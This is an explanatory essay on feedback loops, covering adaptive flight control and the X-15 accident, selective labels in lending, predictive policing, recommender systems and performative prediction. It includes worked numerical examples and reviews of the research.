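A designer can avoid the first failure by restricting the commands, but the last two are harder to avoid because nobody controls the disturbances. The adjustment rule multiplies the tracking error by a measured signal and sums the product over time. A disturbance in the measurement appears in both factors, so the product contains something like the disturbance squared, and the sum keeps growing in one direction. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains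 in the output, so a small disturbance that persists still causes failure, but later. In the scalar example, a disturbance of 0.1 brings the system to the edge of failure in about 240 steps, compared with 23,000 for a disturbance of 0.01.

They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms "with confidence in practical designs". The simulations deserve some trust because other researchers had checked an earlier version and found errors, which the 1983 paper corrects. But the conclusion covers only the algorithms of the time, and the proofs still held for any system that met their assumptions. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, and lists it among failures that the field had since explained and learned to avoid. Anderson also warns that a model fitted while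 one controller is running may be valid only for a limited range of controllers. If the algorithm uses that model to choose a very different controller, the change itself can cause instability.

Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) report in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that most of the answers given to the counterexample in the 1980s and 1990s were qualitative or held only near a particular operating condition, and often relied on persistent excitation. They prove that, for a class of systems that includes the counterexample, all signals stay bounded whatever the command, provided the controller keeps its settings within fixed limits. This rules out runaway in those systems but does not guarantee accurate control.

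### The X-15 accident

The X-15's controller, the MH-96, adjusted its gain by finding the edge of instability rather than by estimating the aircraft's properties. According to NASA, it raised the gain until the control system began to oscillate slightly, then kept the oscillation below a preset size. It cut the gain quickly when the oscillation grew and raised it slowly when there was none (Dydek, 2007, *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*).

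The controller flew 65 times, and pilots generally rated the aircraft that carried it above the other two, especially during re-entry. According to NASA, it kept the aircraft's response nearly constant across flight conditions, and its designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data. But a pilot's own commands could lower the gain at a bad moment. The gain also sometimes rose past the critical level in flight, and the aircraft's motions then diverged.

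On 15 November 1967 the X-15 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. NASA's later review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), calls it the first and only fatal loss of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by three members of the review team (Barshi, Statler and Orr), describes the sequence of events. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the controls and instruments became unreliable. The nose drifted to the right while ground control told Adams that he looked "real good". Just under four minutes after launch, he reported a spin.

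Adams came out of the spin about half a minute later, into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive controller began to swing the control surfaces to their limits at their maximum speed, 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later.

Loop gain, which is the controller's gain multiplied by the effect of the control surfaces, helps to explain the timing. In thin air the surfaces had almost no effect, so the controller raised its gain to the maximum. In the dive, the surfaces regained their effect as the air pressure rose, which increases the loop gain unless the controller lowers its own gain fast enough. Barshi and colleagues note that the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate at or near maximum gain. In Dydek's simulation of the accident, sustained oscillations prevented the gain-changing mechanism from setting the gain correctly.

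The two analyses differ on how much the controller was to blame. Barshi and colleagues hold that the electrical fault started the accident and that an early abort by ground control would very likely have saved the flight. They count the adaptive gain as a contributing factor, although they attribute the final break-up to the oscillations it caused. They also think Adams would probably have prevented those oscillations by switching the controller off when he took manual control, as procedure required.

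Dydek, a control engineer, puts more weight on the controller's lack of any stability guarantee. He replaced the MH-96 in simulation with a modern adaptive controller and concluded that with it all of the X-15's nearly 200 flights would have ended safely. That conclusion goes beyond his evidence, because he simulated an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface rather than an intermittent electrical disturbance, and an automatic program flew the planned course instead of a pilot with misleading instruments. The simulation makes it plausible that a modern controller would not have oscillated, but it does not show whether Adams would have avoided the spin or pulled out of the dive.

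### Repairs

Engineers have several ways to stop the drift in the scalar example, and each requires them to know something in advance or give something up.

Bounds on the parameters keep the controller from moving a setting outside a given range. If engineers know that a lies between 1.2 and 1.8, they can confine â to the same range, which keeps the loop gain between −0.6 and 0.6. The steady push still moves the estimate, but no further than 1.8, and a fall in a to 1.3 causes no burst. But a bound works only if every value inside it is safe in every condition. The MH-96 also had upper and lower limits on its gain, but the upper limit suited thin air.

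A dead zone stops the adjustment whenever the error is small enough for a disturbance to explain it. If the controller ignores deviations below 0.02, a disturbance of 0.01 no longer moves the estimate. A disturbance of 0.03 still does, so engineers need to know roughly how large the disturbances can get. The controller also stops correcting real errors that produce deviations below the threshold.

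Leakage pulls the estimate back towards a default value at every step, so old errors fade unless new data support them. Suppose the default is 1.3, a poor guess, and each step removes 0.1% of the distance to it. The push and the leak then balance at an estimate of about 1.42, close enough to 1.5 for excellent control. But leakage also biases the estimate towards the default when the data are good, and it does not always prevent bursts. One of the papers Åström lists is about bursting in simple adaptive systems with leakage.

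The remaining repair is to supply the missing information by having the controller add a probing signal of 0.1 to its action, with the sign flipped at random. The estimate then stays within about 0.01 of the true value despite the steady push, but the deviation is about 0.1 at every step instead of 0.01. The MH-96's small constant oscillation served a similar purpose. It showed where the edge of instability was, but this required keeping the aircraft close to that edge.

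Probing is often unnecessary when the aim is to control a system rather than to learn about it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) calls it a notable achievement of adaptive control that many controllers can keep a system on target without persistent excitation, even if their estimates never become accurate. Inaccurate estimates do no harm while conditions stay the same, but they matter when conditions change. To protect against that, a designer has to accept some worse actions now, just as a recommender explores by showing items it does not rate highest.

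## Models that choose their own training data

A bank finds out whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it lends the money. If it uses a model to choose borrowers and later retrains the model on its loan records, the model's past decisions determine which cases it can learn from. An adaptive controller also learns from data that its own actions produce, but it measures the system at every step, while the bank gets no repayment data on the applicants it rejects.

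Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops in automated decisions and sorted the loops by the part of the process that a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes back | A speech assistant works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it, so new recordings come mostly from native speakers |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
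| Feature | The measurements the model reads | A borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score |
| Outcome | The result the model tries to predict | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |
| Machine-learning model | Which results enter the training data | A lender learns who repays only among the people it lends to |

A single loan can be part of several of these loops at once, and the loops need different fixes. Better data on rejected applicants would improve the bank's model, but it would not help a borrower who defaulted because the interest rate was high.

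Some loops also make their own effects hard to detect. Pagan and colleagues simulated the sampling loop on a platform with 1,000 users from two groups, one less interested than the other in the item on offer. Users left if they got no recommendation, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. An operator who checked only how well the platform served its current users would have missed this decline, because the users it served poorly had already left.

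### Results for some cases only

Suppose the bank lends to any group whose estimated repayment rate is at least 80%. Applicants from the north and the south of the city both repay 90% of the time, but the bank's early records happen to show rates of 95% for northerners and 75% for southerners. The bank lends to northerners, sees some of them default, and lowers its estimate to 90%. It refuses southerners, so it never sees them repay, and its estimate stays at 75% however often it retrains its model. Lending lets the bank correct its overestimates, but an underestimate that leads it to refuse a group can last indefinitely.

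Statisticians call such records selective labels, where a label is the recorded result that a model learns to predict. The bank can also use them to misjudge people it does accept. If loan officers interview southerners and lend only to the most reliable tenth, 98% of those borrowers might repay. A model trained on the loan records without the interview notes would then predict a 98% repayment rate for southerners in general. Retraining treats the observed cases as a fair sample of all cases, so the model's estimates can be too high or too low.

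In Pagan and colleagues' simulation of this loop, the platform recorded a user's interest in an item only if it had shown them the item. The model quickly learned to predict the responses of the more interested group but stayed inaccurate for the other group much longer. It eventually improved for that group only because noise in the click histories led to unplanned exploration, sometimes making an uninterested user look interested so that the platform showed them the item.

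### Two districts and an urn

Police departments have the same problem when they use recorded crime to decide where to patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed it with an urn model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour, but crimes in the other district go unrecorded.

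Suppose the two districts have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer's first find is in A, the chance of patrolling A rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and another find there raises it to 3/4. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a new one changes the split by less than one percentage point, so early luck affects the split far more than later evidence. The long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of each colour. With one ball of each, every split is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

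A longer initial record reduces the role of luck but preserves any bias it contains. Ensign and colleagues ran tests with two Oakland districts that had 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Even if those districts had equal crime, the urn would send about 62% of patrols, give or take three points, to the one with more records. On average, an error in the split stays the same size after each pass through the loop, so the loop gain is 1 and the loop neither amplifies nor corrects the error.

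Slightly unequal crime raises the gain above 1. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If p is B's share of patrols, B's share of new records is

0.11p / (0.11p + 0.10(1 − p))

When patrols are split equally (p = 50%), B's share of recorded crime is 52.4%, the same as its true share. A department that planned each year's patrols from the previous year's records alone would send 52.4% of them to B in the second year and 54.8% in the third. The odds of a patrol going to B would rise by 10% a year, so B's share would pass 90% after 24 years and approach 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn model also ends with all patrols in B.

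The proof concerns the limit, which may take a very long time to approach. The urn changes slowly because it keeps every old ball. Starting from one ball of each colour, B would typically need about 35 billion recorded crimes to reach a 90% share. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, about 90 recorded crimes would be enough. Software that discards old records changes faster, but a small difference in crime still takes a long time to become a large difference in patrols.

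Residents also report crimes, and their calls do not depend on where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn and find that they weaken the runaway feedback but do not remove the error. For the 10% and 11% districts, if both kinds of record carry equal weight and the reports are accurate, their formula puts B's long-run share at 53.6%. The officer's finds make up about a third of new records, because both districts send in reports every day but only one gets the officer. The loop gain is therefore about 1/3. B's true share is 2.4 points above an even split, and the loop multiplies that lead by 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. If people in one district report less of the crime they suffer, however, the reports add their own bias.

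### Predictive policing in Oakland and after

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a published policing algorithm on real records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). The algorithm came from PredPol, one of the largest US sellers of crime forecasts, and adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It predicts the crime rate in each small square of a city as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

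Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime adds θ expected crimes in total, and ω sets how fast its effect fades. Police give extra attention to the squares with the highest predictions.

Lum and Isaac used drug-crime records from Oakland, where two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. They estimated actual drug use by applying a national health survey to a simulated population that matched the city's demographics, and found that it was spread much more evenly than the arrests. They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups.

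That result reflects bias already in the data. It does not involve feedback, because the predictions had no effect on the records. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added the extra crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm then predicted an increasing concentration of crime in the targeted squares.

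In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it left drug crime out of its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare police records with the health survey. She adds that the feedback result holds even if their estimates of drug use are wrong. That result does depend on the 20%, which they assumed and did not measure. PredPol's objection also partly applies to the feedback result, since victims report most car thefts regardless of where police patrol, and the urn model implies a weaker loop for such crimes.

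Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards a larger share of the records from heavily patrolled places. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department drops 90% of the crimes its officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If the two districts have equal crime, they then contribute equally to the data. With this correction, the urn settles on the true ratio of crime rates. In 300 simulated years with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected predictions fluctuated around the right ratio, while the uncorrected ones varied widely from run to run. A department could filter its data this way without access to the vendor's code.

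The correction works only if officers discover the same fraction of crime wherever they go and every district has some chance of a visit. A real department may not meet these conditions. Ensign and colleagues met the second by choosing each day's district at random, in proportion to predicted crime. If a department always patrols the top-ranked squares, it discovers no crimes in the others, and filtering cannot supply the missing data.

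Later evidence is mixed. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol's founders studied Los Angeles and found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts had picked the hot spots. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but the analysts may have been creating the same feedback loop themselves. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) covers three systems in a simulation of Baltimore. Bias grew in most scenarios unless a change in the data moved police attention to other neighbourhoods. Racial disparities grew in fewer scenarios than disparities between neighbourhoods did. The researchers did not extend the runs because the underlying pattern of crime would have shifted over a longer period, and they could not have separated the effect of that shift from the loop's.

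Ten years after the Oakland study, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still counts predictive policing among the most debated policing strategies. The studies of the full feedback loop were simulations, so they show how the software would respond to skewed records, but not how much patrols skew the records in practice.

### Popular items become more popular

A recommender system can collect clicks only on the items it shows. Those clicks raise the items' predicted appeal, which makes the system more likely to show them again. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) and Mansoury and colleagues (2020) published influential early simulations of this loop. Chaney and colleagues called the problem algorithmic confounding, because a model trained on users' choices cannot easily separate what users like from what an earlier model showed them. They found that it made users'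 behaviour more alike and the recommendations less useful. In both groups' simulations, small initial biases grew into large imbalances between items.

In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2021) reran a simulation several times to see how much of an item's popularity was due to luck. They gave 4,000 simulated users fixed preferences over 200 items and trained a recommender on 0.1% of the possible user–item pairs. At each step, the recommender suggested one new item to each user, recorded whether the user chose it, and was retrained.

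When the system always recommended the item with the highest prediction, the same item could be a hit in one run and a failure in another. A simplified model that describes each item by a single number explains this variation, because it ranks the items identically for everyone, so a chance error in the initial data affects every user at once. Mixing in some random recommendations made popularity more consistent between runs and brought it closer to users' real preferences. It also led users to choose more items at any given point in the run, because better data improved the other recommendations enough to outweigh the choices lost to the random ones. Real users might be less tolerant of random recommendations because, unlike the simulated users, they can leave after a few bad suggestions.

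### Two simulated years on Amazon and Last.fm

Researchers disagree about whether recommenders broaden or narrow what each person consumes. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) examined the question with purchase histories from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They trained eight kinds of recommender on the first months of each dataset, then simulated two years of activity.

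On each simulated day, users made as many choices as they had made on that day in the real data. For each choice, the user followed the recommender with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, which the researchers set at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. A user who followed the recommender picked from a list of 20 items. Otherwise the user picked from a personal set of 40% generally popular items, 40% items from the user's past and 20% unfamiliar ones. At the end of each month, the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices so far.

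They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone consumes every item in their history equally often and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. At the end of the two years, consumption was clearly more even among Last.fm users with higher adoption rates. The effect on Amazon was small and differed between recommenders. Comparing adoption rates therefore suggests that recommendations increase individual variety, at least in music.

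From month to month, however, the users' consumption grew steadily less even at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in variety is illusory and that the feedback loop reduces variety in the long run.

Their data do not support that conclusion as it stands. They report the decline at all adoption rates, including zero, where no user follows a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be its only cause. The simulated users also choose largely from popular items and their own past favourites, which is itself a feedback loop. Part of the decline may also come from the measure. Suppose a customer buys coffee and one new product every month. After one month she has bought each item once, so the Gini coefficient is 0. After two years she has bought coffee 24 times and 24 other products once each, so the coefficient is 0.46, although her habits have not changed.

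Comparing adoption rates at the same date better isolates the effect of recommendations. On that comparison, Last.fm users who followed recommendations more often still had more even consumption after two years. But they did not necessarily discover more music. Under one recommender, SpectralCF, niche artists gained almost no new listeners, and users mostly spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

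There is clearer evidence that demand becomes concentrated across all users, but only on Amazon. With SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for total purchases rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. When adoption rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36%, while those of electrical outlets fell by 86%. Under three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled between zero and full adoption. On Last.fm, this overlap rose by at most about 15%. Concentration grew more slowly over the months, which suggests saturation.

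Retraining may have contributed less to this concentration than the recommenders' initial design. In the accuracy tests before the simulation, the three recommenders that later concentrated Amazon purchases most sharply covered only 2%, 4% and 7% of the items, while the other five covered between 39% and 71%. A recommender that offers everyone the same few products will concentrate sales even if it never learns from those sales. Separating the two effects would require running each recommender again at the same adoption rate without retraining it.

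### What field data add

Simulations show what would follow from their assumptions about how people choose, but only data from real users can test those assumptions. Burghardt and Lerman had to invent their users' preferences, because no real dataset records whether a person would have chosen an item they never saw. Barlacchi and colleagues took the timing and number of purchases from real customers but used a formula to determine what they bought. They also cite work in which a different model of user choice significantly changed the predicted variety.

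Barlacchi and colleagues reviewed experiments and studies on real platforms and found conflicting results. In Lee and Hosanagar's randomised field experiment in retail (2018), individuals explored more while total sales became more concentrated. On Spotify, Anderson and colleagues (2020) and Holtz and colleagues (2020) link recommendations to less varied listening. Different products may explain some of the conflict, since people play a favourite song many times but seldom buy the same book twice.

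Field experiments have real users, but they usually measure the effect of showing them recommendations, not the effect of retraining the model on their responses. If a platform switches recommendations off for a random half of its users, the other half still gets them from a model that may have learned from everyone. To measure the loop, the platform could divide its users into separate populations and retrain the model in some but not in others. The experiment would have to last through many rounds of retraining, leaving some users with an outdated model.

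### Reweighting and random exposure

Platforms can correct for selective exposure if they log the probability with which they showed each item to each user. The method, which the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 for surveys, counts each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of being in the sample. To estimate the share of N users who would click on an item, the platform computes

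(1/N) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

The sum runs over the users who saw the item. Here yᵢ is 1 if user i clicked and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the logged probability of showing the item to that user.

For example, suppose 1,000 football fans would click on a match report 50% of the time and 1,000 other users would click 10% of the time, so the true click rate is 30%. The platform shows the report to 90% of the fans, who click 450 times, and to 10% of the others, who click 10 times. The raw click rate is 460 in 1,000, or 46%. Reweighting divides each group's clicks by the share of the group that saw the report, which gives 450/0.9 = 500 for the fans and 10/0.1 = 100 for the others. The total is 600 clicks among 2,000 users, or 30%. Ensign and colleagues' rule for dropping police records applies the same idea by deleting observations instead of weighting them.

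Small probabilities make the estimate unreliable. If the platform had shown the report to only one of the other 1,000 users, the estimate for the whole group would have depended on that person's response and been either 0% or 100%. Engineers can cap the weights to limit such swings, but a cap brings back some of the original bias. If the probability is zero, there is no response to reweight. A ranking system that always shows the items with the highest scores gives every other item a probability of zero, so reweighting cannot correct its data even with a perfect log.

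Platforms therefore need to keep some of their traffic random, which serves the same purpose as the probing signal in an adaptive controller. With ten million recommendations a day and 1,000 items, a random 1% would show each item 100 times a day. With a million items, the same 1% would show each one about once every ten days. Large platforms usually have to limit random exposure to a smaller set of plausible candidates, which leaves items outside that set unobserved.

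Exploration can do more harm at a bank than at a video site, because a bad loan loses money and can hurt the borrower, but it may still be worthwhile. If the bank in the earlier example refuses 5,000 southerners a year, it could lend to a random one in 50 of them. About ten of those 100 borrowers would default, but a repayment rate of about 90%, with a typical sampling error of three percentage points, would be good evidence that southerners belong above the bank's 80% threshold. This works only if the bank offers the trial loans on its normal terms. If it charged these borrowers a higher interest rate because it considered them risky, the rate itself could cause some of the defaults, and reweighting would not remove that effect.

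## Predictions that change what they predict

A lender that charges risky borrowers more interest can cause some of the defaults it predicts. Suppose 5% of a group of borrowers would default even if the lender predicted no risk and charged its lowest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual default rate. If the lender starts by predicting 5%, it observes a default rate of 7.5%. After retraining on that result, it predicts 7.5% and observes 8.75%. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both approach 10%. An auditor would then find the model accurate, although half of the defaults result from the higher interest rate.

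In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues gave the idea a mathematical framework in 2020, but Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, traces it to work on economic forecasting from almost a century ago. He also points out that a prediction can help cause the outcome it forecasts or help prevent it. Users click on videos because a platform ranks them highly, which makes the ranking look right, while drivers who follow a traffic forecast jam the route it recommends.

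Let R(θ, φ) be the average loss of model θ on data gathered while model φ is in use, where the loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θ induces:

R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ′, θ) for every model θ′

It is performatively optimal if no other model does better when each is judged on the data that it would itself induce:

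R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ′, θ′) for every model θ′

Retraining can settle only on a stable model, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. For the lender, the stable prediction of 10% has an average squared error of 0.09, while a prediction of zero would have an error of only 0.05. The zero prediction would be wrong, since 5% of borrowers would still default, but fewer defaults leave less uncertainty. If each point of predicted risk instead added 0.9 points of real risk, retraining would settle at 50%. Each borrower would then be as likely to default as to repay, and the error of 0.25 would be the highest of any possible prediction. Predicting that everyone will default would give the same error as predicting that nobody will, because both predictions make the outcome equally easy to guess. So even an optimal model can be bad for borrowers if its loss measures only prediction error.

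### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever model it starts from, if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can shift when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they induce differ by at most εd, measured as the average distance the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a high value means the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change.

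If the deployed model changes by d, the data move by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. The best model is where the slope is zero, and that point moves by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies a difference between two models by at most

ρ = εβ/γ

The theorem requires ρ to be below 1, which is the loop-gain condition applied to the worst case. A loop that fails this condition may still settle, because ρ combines the strongest response and the weakest curvature found anywhere.

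As in other strong loops, convergence slows as this factor approaches 1 (*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, 2026). The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that in practice engineers stop retraining once the updates are small enough. But with a factor of 0.95, the remaining distance to the stable model can be 19 times the last update.

In a simple example, a shop buys an amount θ of advertising for a product, and each unit of advertising brings in revenue z. Advertising makes the product better known, so z has mean 1 + εθ. If the advertising costs θ²/2, the profit is θz − θ²/2, and the loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed, θ²/2 − θz. Both γ and β are 1 here, so the theorem requires ε < 1. At each retraining, the shop treats the current value of z as fixed and chooses the most profitable θ, which gives

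θ(t+1) = 1 + εθ(t)

The stable point is 1/(1 − ε). To find the optimum, the shop has to include the effect of advertising in the loss before minimising it. The average loss is then (1/2 − ε)θ² − θ. If ε is below one half, this is lowest at θ = 1/(1 − 2ε).

| ε | First four retrainings, starting from 0 | Retraining settles at | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, 1.25, 1.31, 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.18 | 2.5 | None: profit keeps rising with θ |
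| 1.1 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64 | Never | None: profit keeps rising with θ |

At ε = 0.25, the shop earns 0.89 at the stable point but would earn 1 at the optimum. It buys too little advertising because it doesn't count the revenue that more advertising would create. At ε = 1.1, advertising keeps growing, like the microphone signal with a loop gain of 1.1.

The gap between the stable and optimal models depends on the loss. If the shop only wanted to predict z, it could minimise half the squared error, (θ − z)²/2, which differs from the loss above by z²/2. This extra term affects the choice of model only when the model influences z. With this loss, the stable and optimal models are both 1/(1 − ε), provided that the model does not affect the spread of z.

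Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank whose applicants change the features it uses to score them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a standard version of this setup, in which applicants respond to a weight θ by changing a feature from x to x − εθ. If the score measures risk, savings have a weight of −2, and ε = 0.25, applicants raise their reported savings by 0.5. If their ability to repay has not changed, the bank's next training data will show a weaker link between savings and repayment than the old model's weight implies.

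The theorem does not cover neural networks in general, because their loss is not strongly convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the theory to them and adapts the credit-scoring simulation. Its version replaces an applicant's manipulable features with those of another applicant chosen at random. The researchers expect retraining to teach the network to rely less on these features. They wrote the rule for how applicants respond, so the simulation tests how retraining handles that response but does not show how real applicants would respond.

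Prediction errors can also shrink for the wrong reason. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, simulated a loop that replaces some of the true values in the training data with values scattered around the model's own predictions. A house-price model could create such a loop if buyers paid roughly what it predicted. Let p be the share of values replaced and s the variance of the scatter, as a multiple of the variance V of the model's errors. If V₀ is the noise in the original data, and one ignores errors in fitting, each round gives roughly

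V(t+1) = p·s·V(t) + (1 − p)·V₀

The loop gain is p·s. In the simulation, the errors spread without limit when p = 1 and s = 3. They hardly changed when p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, for which the formula gives a variance of 99% of the original noise. With p = 1 and s = 0, they shrank towards zero because the model was predicting its own earlier output. The model would have learned nothing more about what houses are worth, even though the falling error would look like progress. Veprikov and colleagues tested only linear models on synthetic data.

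### How strongly search ranking steers clicks

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping-comparison services in search results and displaying its own prominently. The case depended partly on how much a result's position on the page affects traffic. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured this effect without access to Google's systems in *An engine not a camera* (2024). They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly left a page of search results unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The extension made these changes in about 40 milliseconds, before the page became visible. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google.

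Moving the first result to second place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%. Moving it to third place cut the rate by 27 percentage points, to about 16%. On searches where Google displayed shopping boxes, which made up only 3.2% of the data, the first result lost 66% of its clicks from the combination of dropping one place and having advertisements and boxes on the page.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the rankings as close to performatively stable. A search engine that ranked results by raw clicks would therefore keep the top two in whichever order it had already shown them. The random swaps still reveal a difference in quality, because Google's own first choice received more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there.

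The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the sample may not represent typical users. But the Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in the UK, which makes the size of the effect more credible. Each change applied to a single search, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to months of worse rankings. It also measures only how rankings affect clicks. The loop gain also depends on how much those clicks change later rankings, so the loop could be weak even if position has a large effect on clicks.

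Position has a smaller effect on search advertisements. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, about 21% of the second slot's average click rate. Performative power is the extent to which a platform can change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey, shows that the effect of position gives a lower bound on this power if one user's clicks do not influence another's. That assumption is reasonable for private searches but less so for a social network, where people see what others share.

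### Thresholds and strong influence

Many institutions act only when a prediction crosses a cutoff, so a tiny change in a model can change how they treat someone. No finite ε describes such a response. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff can get extra help. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

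One example of this difficulty is a model that outputs a single number, θ. The outcome is 1 if θ is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is higher. If the model predicts 0, the outcome is 1. Retraining on the latest data then changes the prediction to 1, which makes the outcome 0. The prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

Farina and Perdomo show that randomising among models solves this problem. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A random choice among all the models such an algorithm has produced is approximately stable, no matter how people respond to predictions. In the example, retraining on all the data so far instead of only the latest gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, and so on, approaching the cutoff. But if a school randomised this way, whether a student near the cutoff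 gets help could depend on which model the school drew.

The guarantee holds however strong the model's influence is. For convex losses in general, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Finding a single stable model can be much harder. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that the problem is PPAD-complete once ρ is clearly above 1. This places it among the hardest problems in a class where a solution always exists but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

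Farina and Perdomo argue that their result helps to explain why common training methods prevent runaway feedback. But stability is weaker protection than that suggests, as the shop example shows. Suppose ε is 1.1 and the shop can buy at most 100 units of advertising. Retraining raises θ to 100, where each unit brings in 111 on average. The best choice within the budget is still 100, so the model is performatively stable, but only because the runaway has reached saturation.

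Hardt's approach is to weaken the loop. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Let s be the part of the watch time that does not depend on the prediction, and b the extra minutes watched per predicted minute. Engineers often add a penalty δ on large predictions to keep a model from fitting noise. Here it also reduces the loop gain to b/(1 + δ):

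f(t+1) = (s + b·f(t))/(1 + δ)

With b = 1.2 and no penalty, the predicted watch time f grows without limit. With a penalty of δ = 1, the loop gain is 0.6, and the prediction for a video with s = 2 settles at 2.5 minutes. People then watch it for 5 minutes, so the prediction is stable but only half the true figure. If b is the same for every video, all predictions shrink in the same proportion and the ranking still follows s, which Hardt calls the stable signal.

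If b differs between videos, the ranking can be wrong. A video with s = 3 and b = 0.5 would settle at 2 minutes, while the video with s = 2 and b = 1.2 would settle at 2.5 minutes. The platform would rank the second video higher because its audience is easier to influence. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, and he notes that the settled predictions then need not be proportional to the stable signal.

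### Unknown, delayed and shared responses

An operator seldom knows in advance how strong the feedback is. Hardt shows how to calculate it from three consecutive models if the response is linear and does not change over time. The loop gain is the ratio of the second change to the first. In the shop example with ε = 0.25, the first three models are 0, 1 and 1.25. The changes between them are 1 and 0.25, so the loop gain is 0.25. The shop could then calculate the stable point without further retraining.

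Hardt also shows that the method no longer isolates the feedback if conditions change between rounds. If the product's basic revenue per unit rises from 1 to 1.1 before the third model, that model becomes 1.35 and the estimated gain rises to 0.35, although the feedback is no stronger. His calculation also assumes unlimited data. With real samples, noise would make the estimate unreliable near the stable point, where successive models barely differ. Adaptive controllers that work well lose information for the same reason.

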